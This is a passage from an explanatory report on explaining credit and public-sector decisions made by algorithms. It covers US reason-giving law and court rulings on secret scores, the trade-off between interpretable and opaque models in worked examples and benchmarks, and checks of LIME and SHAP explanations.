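The commentary doesn't require the bank to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so its letter could simply list "length of residence". She would learn what to ask about, but not why the bank thinks recent movers are a risk.

The network has no rows to compare. The bank could use input scores instead, and the scores in the earlier example (0.04 for the move and 0.03 for the bill) would give the same two reasons. That satisfies the law only if those were the principal reasons. The CFPB (2022), the federal consumer finance regulator, stated in a circular that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, this applies even when a model is so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB allowed for after-the-fact methods but warned that they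 only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate.

Under a second circular (CFPB, 2023), lenders may not simply tick a box on the regulator's sample form if none of the printed reasons is the real one. For instance, if the network marked someone down for where she shops, a tick beside "insufficient income" would be false.

Neither circular is still in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the bureau's acting head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents while reviewing them.

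The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. A lender that can't say why its network refused an applicant still breaks the law if it sends her a guess. But lenders no longer have the regulator's explanation of how the duty to give reasons applies to new models, and the regulator may also be less likely to enforce that duty.

### Two American rulings on secret scores

When a public body makes the decision, the US Constitution also requires due process, meaning fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Two courts reached very different conclusions about whether secret scores satisfy this requirement.

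In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in a car that had been used in a shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison referred to his high-risk rating from COMPAS, the program with the secret formula. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

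In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the facts used to calculate his COMPAS score, since they came from public records and his own answers. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have given the same one without the score. But the court ruled that judges may not let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required any report that includes a score to warn judges of its limits, including that the formula is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether it is fair to minority offenders. A judge who reads the warning learns to be careful with the score, but not whether it is too high or too low for a particular defendant.

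The Houston school district used secret scores to help decide which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated them by comparing pupils' test results with the results its software predicted. The teachers' union sued, and its expert could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because scores for the whole district would have to be recalculated at considerable cost, and other teachers' scores might change.

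In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. He noted that someone could lose their job because of a typing mistake or a fault in the code, and that nobody might be able to find the error. He did not order SAS to reveal its software, writing that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm denies people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The case never reached a final verdict because the district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

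These cases suggest that a secret score may be acceptable as one consideration among several, but not when it determines a public body's decision and nobody can check it. However, a judge may give a score more weight than he realises, which makes this distinction less reliable. Being able to check the inputs matters because errors are easy to make. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, and Rudin points out that if people mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than half of all defendants will have at least one mistake on their form.

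Neither ruling favours interpretable models as such. The Houston judge cared whether teachers could verify their scores, which they couldn't have done even with a simple formula if SAS had kept it secret. A published neural network might have served them better, because they could have rerun it on corrected data even without understanding why it gave the answer it did.

### What bank supervisors will accept

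Bank supervisors mainly want to prevent faulty models from endangering banks. For instance, a bank whose model underestimates defaults may hold too little capital to absorb its losses. Their approval of a model doesn't release the bank from its duties to applicants.

In July 2025 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, revised its guide to the models that banks use to calculate such risks. The ECB expects models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. A later update kept both expectations, according to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*. The guide comes closer than any of the laws to favouring interpretable models, because a bank could not justify the complexity of a network that predicts no better than a points table. But a bank may still use a network if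 it can explain it adequately and the network predicts enough better than the table to justify the added complexity.

In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) suggest how supervisors could handle this trade-off. The views are their own, not necessarily the Bank's. Developers might have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", supervisors could let a bank use it even if it fell somewhat short of their standards for explanation.

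Such a waiver would come with safeguards. The bank might have to test the model frequently, monitor its outputs, and install automatic cut-offs that stop it in extreme conditions. If the model were used for decisions that matter greatly to customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using it as soon as a serious flaw appeared. For capital calculations, supervisors could allow opaque models only for some kinds of loan, or set a minimum for the bank's estimated risk, regardless of the model's output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want supervisors to train their own staff, who may struggle to assess even interpretable models.

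American supervisors have since become less demanding. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to assess a model and comparison with other models as an alternative. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for not following the guidance, but they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It also excludes hand-coded rules that have no statistical theory behind them, so a bank that followed Robbins's advice would have no model to report.

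Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew an examiners' booklet on model risk. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the booklet had called for a judgment on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. So an American bank in late 2026 has less official guidance than it had two years earlier on both managing opaque models and explaining refusals.

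### Should the law require an interpretable model?

Rudin proposes two measures that would each go further than any of these rules. One would ban opaque models that have an equally good interpretable alternative. The other, which is milder, would require reporting how accurate interpretable methods are. She suggests that selling an opaque model when such an alternative exists could count as a form of false advertising.

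Companies would object that they make money from secrecy, and Rudin agrees that those charging for each prediction could lose their profits if customers could use a simple formula for free. She gives the example of BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities during the 2018 California wildfires, when other models rated it as dangerous. Outsiders can't find out what went wrong, but she concedes that the company might never have developed the technology if it had been forced to reveal its models. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public, which she thinks would attract academics and charities.

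A legislature could also require models to be interpretable without requiring companies to publish them. The bank's staff and an auditor could read the points table, and a court could settle disputes about what applicants may see, as courts now do under the GDPR. This would protect the company's income better than publication, but refused applicants would depend on other people to find mistakes.

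Some defenders of secrecy say that applicants would game a published model. Rudin answers that a well-designed system should let people raise their credit score only by becoming more creditworthy. Paying off debts fits that standard, but SCHUFA's address criterion fits it less well, because someone who delays moving to gain points may be no more likely to repay.

Cost is a more serious objection to the ban than to the reporting duty. Under the ban, organisations could use an opaque model only when no equally good interpretable one exists, and failing to find one doesn't prove that. A small lender might spend a year looking and still be sued by someone who looked harder. Rudin herself warns that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

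Someone would also have to decide what "equal" means. Suppose the bank tests both models on 1,000 old loans, and the network is right about 914 of them and the points table about 908. The models give different answers on 40 loans, of which the network gets 23 right and the table 17. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 43 percent of the time, so a regulator might call them equal and ban the network. If the bank tests 10,000 loans and every figure is ten times larger, the split is 230 to 170. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 0.3 percent of the time. The network's lead is still 0.6 percentage points, but it is now clearly better, so the bank could keep it just by running a larger test.

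The law would therefore have to specify how large a difference matters and which mistakes to count, since a model can be better at spotting defaulters but worse at recognising reliable borrowers. It would also need a definition of "interpretable" for each field. Who builds the interpretable competitor matters too, because the company selling the network has an incentive to build a poor one.

The reporting duty avoids some of these difficulties. The bank would publish that the network was right about 91.4 percent of loans and the table about 90.8 percent, and regulators, customers and journalists could argue about whether the extra 0.6 points justified using a model that gives no reasons. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to make companies build the interpretable model carefully. That fear would work more reliably if companies also had to give outside researchers the test data, so that anyone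 who doubted the 90.8 percent figure could try to build a more accurate interpretable model.

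## Building an interpretable model and measuring what it loses

A bank has to build an interpretable model to find out how well one would have done, whether or not the law makes it report the result. This is hard because the computer has to find an accurate small model among an enormous number of inaccurate ones. The methods differ for decision trees, points tables and additive models.

### Growing a decision tree

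Every path through a decision tree's questions ends in an answer, called a leaf. With enough leaves, a tree could get every old loan right by giving each loan its own leaf. But nobody could read such a tree, and it would do badly on new loans because it would have memorised accidents in the old ones. Some algorithms therefore look for the tree with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of leaves

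The bank chooses λ (lambda), the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.05, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by more than 5 percentage points.

Suppose the bank has just twelve old loans.

| Borrowers | Loans | With a late bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students living with their parents | 3 | 1 | All repaid |
| Students living elsewhere | 3 | 2 | All defaulted |
| Non-students living with their parents | 3 | 2 | All defaulted |
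| Non-students living elsewhere | 3 | 1 | All repaid |

Here is how five possible trees score.

| Questions in the tree | Leaves | Mistakes | Error rate | Leaf penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same answer for everyone) | 1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Late bill? | 2 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Student? If so, with parents? | 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Student? Then, for everyone, with parents? | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
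| All three questions for everyone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The four-leaf tree has the lowest total. If the bank raised the penalty λ above about 0.17, the tree that gives everyone the same answer would have the lowest total instead.

CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, would probably miss the four-leaf tree because it picks the single most useful question first, then does the same within each branch. It would start with the question about late bills, which alone classifies eight of the twelve loans correctly, while either of the others classifies only six. After that, no single question improves either branch, so CART would either stop with four mistakes or keep splitting until it had all eight leaves.

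Newer algorithms such as GOSDT compare whole trees and can rule out many at once without trying each one. After finding the tree that scores 0.20, for example, they can skip all trees with five or more leaves, since the penalty for those leaves alone is at least 0.25. With thousands of possible questions, even this can take too long. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recommend first training a boosted-trees model, an opaque model that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The search for a single tree is then limited to the questions that the opaque model used.

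The statistician Leo Breiman, who helped invent CART, gave trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that he had graded CART, not decision trees in general, and that there may be accurate small trees that CART can't find. The evidence that finding such trees improves accuracy is mixed. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared GOSDT's trees with trees grown one question at a time on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and GOSDT's were slightly less accurate. They also took about a hundred times as long to train, but they were much smaller, so the better search seems to have made them easier to read.

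### Learning a points table

The earlier bank had only five considerations, so it could try all 7,776 possible tables. With ten considerations, each worth from −5 to 5 points, there would be almost 26 billion tables, so the computer needs a shortcut.

Building an interpretable model can start with logistic regression, which gives each consideration a decimal weight. To estimate someone's risk, the computer adds up the weights that apply, plus a constant, and converts the total s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). It chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. This method penalizes confident mistakes most. If a borrower defaults after the model estimated the risk at 5 percent, the penalty is −ln(0.05), or 3.0. If the estimate had been 27 percent, the penalty would have been only 1.3.

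The bank then limits the number of rows and turns the weights into whole numbers. Plain rounding can make the model much worse, as in this invented example, where more points mean more risk.

| Consideration | Learned weight | Rounded | Doubled, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill paid late in the past two years | 1.4 | 1 | 3 |
| Repayments above 35 percent of income | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| Less than two years in the same job | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
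| Moved in the past two years | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Plain rounding makes late bills and high repayments count equally and removes the other two considerations. Doubling the weights before rounding keeps all four in roughly the right proportions. The bank then halves the points before converting them into a risk, which undoes the doubling. If the constant is −3, someone with no points has a risk of 5 percent, someone with four points has 27 percent, and someone with all seven has 62 percent. FasterRisk, an algorithm designed to build such tables, tries many multipliers and chooses the roundings together so that their errors partly cancel out.

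### Adding up curves

In logistic regression, each extra year of age changes the total by the same amount. Rudin says she knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare where that would be appropriate. The risk of re-arrest, for instance, falls with age and then levels off. An additive model can represent this because it learns a separate curve for each input.

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used method for learning such curves. It starts with flat curves and goes through the inputs one at a time, over and over, nudging each curve to reduce the remaining errors. Suppose the model starts by giving every borrower a risk of 20 percent, but 30 percent of those with a new job defaulted. It raises the curve for new jobs by perhaps one point, not the full ten, and moves on to income. Many people with new jobs also have low incomes, so the small steps let the two inputs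 share the blame. With large steps, whichever input came first would get nearly all of it. (Real EBMs adjust the total s from the logistic formula instead of the percentages.)

No purely additive model could get all twelve toy loans right. Living with parents is a good sign for students and a bad one for everybody else, so no fixed number of points for it would work. An EBM can handle this by adding a small table for a pair of inputs, in this case two-by-two. A model with a few such tables is still readable, but one with fifty would not be.

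### Why a simple model may be there to find

Breiman noticed that many very different models often predict a dataset about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people describe the same crime in different ways. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one:

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

Here F is the family of models the bank is considering, such as all trees with up to 50 leaves. L(f) is the error rate of model f on the training data, f* is the best model in F, and θ (theta) is the extra error the bank will accept. If f* gets 27 percent of the training loans wrong and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that gets 28 percent or fewer wrong.

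*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. It assumes that for every complex model, some simple model makes nearly the same predictions. By analogy, if every place in a country is within 10 kilometres of a bus stop, then any region with room for a circle of 10 kilometres' radius must contain a bus stop, and a region with room for four separate circles of that size must contain at least four. The places represent complex models, the bus stops simple ones, and the region the Rashomon set.

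The argument depends on the assumption that simple models lie close to complex ones. If simple models are too sparse, even a large Rashomon set may contain none. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for trees by noting that any boosted-trees model is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that tree may have far too many leaves to read, so the equivalence doesn't show that a tree that fits on one page would come close. Nobody can be sure of this for a new dataset without trying. If several very different methods score about the same, which is easy to check, trying is more likely to be worthwhile, because Semenova and colleagues suggest that the Rashomon set may well be large.

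### How noise helps simple models

Outcomes are noisy when cases that look the same in the data turn out differently. Two borrowers with identical files may fare differently because one later loses her job. Suppose that without any noise, model A would be wrong about 10 percent of loans and model B about 20 percent. If chance then reverses 30 percent of the outcomes, model A is wrong about 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 34 percent, and by the same calculation model B is wrong about 38 percent. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four. If the bank accepts five points of extra error, the noise has brought B into the Rashomon set.

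Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another way in which noise favours simple models, this time through the choices of the people building them:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample of cases to the next.
2. Complex models then fit accidents in the training data and do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts notice this when they test on data they held back, so they switch to a simpler family of models.
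4. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models is almost as good as the best.

They observed the last step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. They also cite reports that between 8 and 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are noisy.

By contrast, when a complicated rule determines every outcome exactly, very few models may do well. Rudin and colleagues point out that anyone trying to imitate an opaque model faces this situation, because a model such as the bank's network always gives the same output for the same file. A small tree may therefore imitate the network poorly and still predict defaults about as well as the network does.

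The amount of noise in lending data depends partly on what the bank records. If two years of account transactions show who is about to run out of money, some defaults that looked random in a four-row table become predictable. A complex model may then have a larger advantage over a simple one, so the theory is more reliable for data the bank already has than for data it could collect.

### The FICO loan data

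In 2018 the American credit scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, held a competition to explain opaque models. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no model of the competition's loan data could be both accurate and interpretable. The data included 23 facts about each borrower's credit history and whether they defaulted. Rudin and colleagues report the following results.

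| Model | Readable? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% ± 2.0 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Logistic regression | Mostly | 73.1% ± 2.3 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| Eight-layer neural network | No | 72.2% ± 2.2 | 0.792 ± 0.026 |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | Yes | 72.4% ± 1.2 | 0.791 ± 0.010 |
| Boosted trees | No | 72.3% ± 2.4 | 0.789 ± 0.028 |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | No | 69.7% ± 1.7 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |
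| Tree with seven leaves | Yes | about 72% | not given |

In the two-layer model, several small additive models each handle one kind of fact, such as missed payments, and another small model combines their results. Computing the seven-leaf tree took 8.1 seconds, and computing the 11-input additive model took 3.15 seconds.

AUC measures how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters had estimated risks of 30 and 12 percent, and three people who repaid had 20, 10 and 5 percent. The defaulter has the higher estimated risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the level of risk at which the bank starts refusing people.

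The numbers after the ± are the spread of each model's scores across ten folds. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained each model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The best additive model led boosted trees by 0.017, which is smaller than the spread of either model's scores. The lead could still be real, because some folds may have been harder for every model. It would be rash to conclude that the additive model is better, but the opaque models had no visible advantage.

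Models that did equally well also relied on different facts. Researchers can measure this by shuffling one column of the data among the borrowers and seeing how much worse a model does. Shuffling an outside estimate of each borrower's risk raised the boosted trees' errors by 18 percent and the two-layer model's by only 1 percent. The two-layer model relied more on how often people had recently applied for credit. A bank that chooses between such models is therefore choosing which reasons it will give the people it refuses. Programs can now list the whole Rashomon set for some kinds of model. For data on re-arrest, one program listed the 1,365 best small trees so that people could look for one that was fair and made sense.

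These results have limits. Rudin's group developed the interpretable models it was testing, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones. The results also come from a single dataset, on which even the best model misclassified about a quarter of the borrowers. According to the theory, simple models should do well on data like this.

### What larger comparisons found

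A diagram from DARPA, the American military's research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin calls the diagram fictional and says it is a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. A few accurate interpretable models are enough to show that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but they don't show how often one occurs.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" for data in tables. The review *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* covered 143 papers and 430 datasets, and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger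 datasets and those with more inputs, though this advantage narrowed over time.

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues, from January 2026, is larger. It covers 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, 137 where the task was to predict a number and 79 where it was to predict yes or no. It includes no opaque models, so it can't show what anyone loses by avoiding them, but it does help with choosing among interpretable ones. EBMs did best overall, and the ranking of methods was fairly stable for predicting numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include loan defaults, EBMs were only slightly ahead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Facts about a dataset, such as its size, didn't reliably predict which method would do best, so a bank has to try several.

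The most useful comparison of EBMs with opaque models is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. With every method tuned and several versions of each combined, EBM scored 1,292, while the boosted-trees methods CatBoost and LightGBM scored 1,489 and 1,532. At those ratings, CatBoost should beat EBM on about 76 percent of datasets and LightGBM should beat it on about 80 percent. EBM should beat an untuned random forest, which is also opaque and is rated 1,000, on about 84 percent.

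The Elo ratings are evidence of an average trade-off between interpretability and performance. But Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a bank can't use it to work out whether switching to an interpretable model would lose it two loans in a thousand or fifty. The claims that there is no strict trade-off and that opaque models usually win can both be true if most of the wins are small.

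### Where opaque models clearly win

The gap is large on some tables. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compared models using the macro F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, penalises both false alarms and misses, and weights every category equally.

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Single decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of forest on a plot of land | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.476 |
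| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.224 |
| Credit risk | 0.716 | 0.645 | 0.701 |
| High or low income | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.782 |

The forest data fit the theory about noise, since the land seems to determine forest type almost completely. The gesture data fit it less clearly, because even boosted trees do poorly there. The comparison leaves out EBMs and optimised trees, which might have narrowed the gaps.

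Elhadri and colleagues narrowed them with a neural network whose internal features they described by short rules. The network scored 0.878 on the forest data and 0.634 on the gestures, and they call it fully interpretable. But a single forest prediction used 115 of these features on average, so someone would have to read more than a hundred rules to follow it. Some of those rules would be incomplete, because the method couldn't always find one that described a feature.

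Large neural networks are far ahead on images and text. Rudin attributes this to the low noise in these problems, since a photograph of a chair always has a chair in it. Nobody has a points table that can do what a large language model does. Rudin and colleagues would allow opaque models where building an interpretable one is impractical, where no reason is needed, or where the model is always right.

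Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge, because they compete on the ordinary tables where interpretable models do best. Developers train such a network in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A bank can then give it a table of old loans and some new applications, and get predictions without training anything. *TabPFN-2.5* (November 2025) reported beating a wide range of existing methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Its successor, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), has 220 million learned numbers. It is rated 1,866 on the TabArena benchmark, against 1,404 for tuned LightGBM, which means it should beat LightGBM on about 93 percent of datasets. (Ratings change as new methods join, so neither figure is comparable with EBM's 1,292 from 2025.) Prior Labs sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in strong results, but *TabAbax* (Cheng,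 Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a competing model, also ranks TabPFN-3.5 ahead of that model on a second benchmark, BeyondArena.

Prior Labs also reports that someone using tuned LightGBM on the TabArena datasets could reduce error by an average of 16.4 percent by switching to the best method for each dataset. If a loan model with an AUC of 0.79 improved by that much, its distance from a perfect score would shrink from 0.21 to about 0.176, giving an AUC of about 0.824. A bank would care about a gain of that size, but the 16.4 percent is an average over many subjects, and the gain in lending may be smaller because of noise.

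BeyondArena is closer to a lender's situation because some of its 142 datasets test models on a later period or on groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. There, a tuned CatBoost was about level with TabICLv2, a foundation model well ahead of it in TabArena. Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks of an older type still did best on later periods, new groups and very large tables. Banks always use their models on later applicants, so they should expect less from a foundation model than its TabArena rating suggests.

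Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, because they can't, no longer holds for tabular data in general. It may still hold for lending, where chance events after the loan is made strongly affect whether the borrower repays. But the FICO results above don't include the new models, so a bank that wants to show it loses nothing by using a points table now has to test the table against these stronger models.

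### Running a fair test

The bank can measure its own loss with a few weeks' work.

1. **Lock away the final test data.** These should be the most recent loans with known outcomes, since the model will be used on later applicants. Nobody looks at them until the end.
2. **Try the opaque models first.** Rudin and colleagues recommend this because it is quick and gives the interpretable models a score to aim for. In late 2026, the candidates should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model. If all the methods score about the same, a simple one will probably do so too.
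3. **Build several interpretable models with equal effort.** They should get the same data, the same folds and the same number of attempts at tuning. TabArena, for example, allows most methods 200 random settings besides the default. A sparse additive model is the easiest to start with, followed by an optimised tree and a points table.
4. **Compare the models fold by fold.** Averages can hide a consistent difference or make an accidental one look important.
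5. **Have loan officers read the interpretable models.** They may spot mistakes in the data. The bank then corrects these and trains all the models again, including the opaque ones.
6. **Test the finalists once on the locked-away loans.** The bank reports the difference with a range of uncertainty, even if it is disappointing.

Here is an invented example of the fourth step.

| Fold | Network's AUC | Points table's AUC | Difference |
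|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.766 | 0.002 |
| Average | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.005 |

Although each model's score varies by more than 0.04 between folds, much more than the 0.005 difference between the models, the network scores higher in all five folds, by between 0.002 and 0.008. The points table therefore probably does lose something, though not much. The folds share most of their training data, so these five results are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be. Repeating the test with new random splits helps with small datasets, and TabArena does this ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases.

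The fifth step can improve accuracy as well as understanding. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which made the predictions more accurate. A benchmark with fixed data can't measure this benefit. An opaque model can also use the corrected data, though, so it would be unfair to compare the improved points table with a network trained before the corrections.

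Unequal tuning is probably the easiest way to get the wrong answer. An earlier study found that a type of additive neural network could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and attribute the earlier result to settings that prevented the EBMs from using any pairs of inputs. A comparison is similarly unfair when a company tests its carefully tuned network against a CART tree, or when a critic of opaque models tests a carefully tuned points table against an untuned network.

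Comparing scores from different tests is also unreliable. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their network's results on five folds with published results that other researchers had obtained from a single split of the data. When scores differ by one or two points, the choice of split alone could determine which model ranks higher. The datasets may also be unsuitable. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, rejecting others because they were duplicates, had quality problems or didn't involve a real prediction task.

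Looking at the test data too often also produces false winners. Suppose the bank tries 20 models that are each right 73 percent of the time, and tests each on its own sample of 1,000 loans. By luck alone, the best of them will on average appear to be right nearly 76 percent of the time. Testing all 20 on the same 1,000 loans usually shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. Rudin recalls that papers used to be full of tiny improvements that researchers suspected came from repeated runs or from preparing the data slightly differently.

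Finally, the bank has to translate the result into loans, because it can't tell from a 0.005 drop in AUC how many people would be affected. Suppose that on 10,000 old loans, each model would have refused 1,000 people. Of those refused by the network, 420 defaulted, compared with 408 of those refused by the table. Using the table would have meant 12 more defaults and 12 more refusals of people who repaid. The bank can weigh this against being able to give all 1,000 refused applicants their reasons.

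## Testing explanations of an opaque model before relying on them

If the bank decides its network's extra accuracy is worth having, it can keep the network and explain each refusal afterwards. Before relying on the explanations, it should test whether they accurately describe what the network computes. It should also test whether its staff make better decisions with the explanations than without them, because explanations can pass one test and fail the other.

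### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

To score each input's effect on an output, LIME makes altered copies of the file, runs the opaque model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. According to Babic and Cohen, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the opaque model's output for it, and g(z) is the simple model's. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original file. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses.

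Take one input, the loan applicant's existing repayments of 600 euros a month. Suppose the bank changes only this and the network gives these risks:

| Existing repayments | 450 | 550 | 600 | 650 | 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

If LIME uses only the copies within 50 euros of the original, it estimates that risk rises by 4 percentage points per 100 euros. If it gives all five files equal weight, it estimates a rise of about 2.2 points. The applicant needs to lower her risk from 0.13 to 0.10. The first estimate implies that cutting her repayments by 75 euros would be enough, but she wouldn't qualify under the network until she had cut them by 150. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics can't settle how to define closeness. Somebody has to choose a definition, and the applicant may never be told about it.

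SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It adds the facts about an applicant one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each fact changes the model's output. The example here covers only the woman's recent move and her late bill, leaving out her job.

| Facts included | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither (average applicant) | 0.08 |
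| Move only | 0.10 |
| Late bill only | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.15 |

If SHAP adds the move first, the move raises the risk by 0.02 and the bill then raises it by 0.05. If it adds the bill first, the bill raises the risk by 0.01 and the move then raises it by 0.06. The move's score is the average of 0.02 and 0.06, or 0.04, and the bill's is the average of 0.05 and 0.01, or 0.03. The two scores add up to 0.07, the difference between 0.08 and 0.15.

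Although these scores are correct by SHAP's definition, the applicant could easily misread them. If she subtracted 0.03 for the bill, she would expect a risk of 0.12 without it, which is still too high for a loan. Her risk without the bill would actually be 0.10, and the bank would accept her. Most of the extra risk comes from the combination of the two facts, and SHAP splits that part between them.

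The scores also depend on what the bank substitutes for a missing fact. Comparing her with the average accepted applicant, for example, could give different scores. With 300 inputs there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations of facts to include, so software usually estimates the scores from a small sample of them.

### The "bait and switch" charge

Babic and Cohen call such methods a "bait and switch", because people ask for the reasons behind a decision and get reasons drawn from a different model. They invent a law school that admits students on their college grades and an admission test. With 150 made-up applicants, a simple weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains it with a straight line that closely matches the network's curved boundary near a test score of 165. An applicant with a score of 175 would conclude from the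 line that she needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4.

The school could fit a new line to each applicant's case, as LIME does. But then two rejected applicants might find that each would have been admitted under the other's formula. Babic and Cohen compare this to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why the judge denied him parole. The clerk sees that everyone granted parole that morning had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the prisoner's lack of one as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, the clerk would know not to give that as the reason, but an explanation algorithm can't distinguish a sensible pattern from a silly one.

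The comparison is a little unfair to LIME. The clerk only looked at past decisions, while LIME reruns the model on altered files, which is like asking the judge to decide the same case again with a diploma added. A curve's slope also varies along it, so two applicants can receive different explanations that are both accurate for small changes to their own files. The criticism is justified when an organisation presents LIME's straight-line approximation as the rule it applied, or lets applicants plan by it without saying how large a change it holds for.

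### Measuring fidelity

Rudin's objection that 90 percent agreement leaves one explanation in ten wrong can understate the problem. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 out of 10,000 applicants. An imitation that accepted everybody would agree with the network 90 percent of the time and explain none of the refusals. The bank needs to measure agreement separately for the people it refuses. Even two models that agree on every output may use different facts, and assuming otherwise was the mistake in the dispute about COMPAS and race.

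Another check is to make a heat map for a wrong label as well as the correct one, which takes little effort and would show whether the two differ. Rudin's maps for a husky and a flute were nearly identical. She complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, where it looks convincing. The maps could be the same for every label, and the model could always be wrong, without anyone noticing. She would prefer to call many such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since they show how a model's outputs vary with its inputs but not how the model calculates them.

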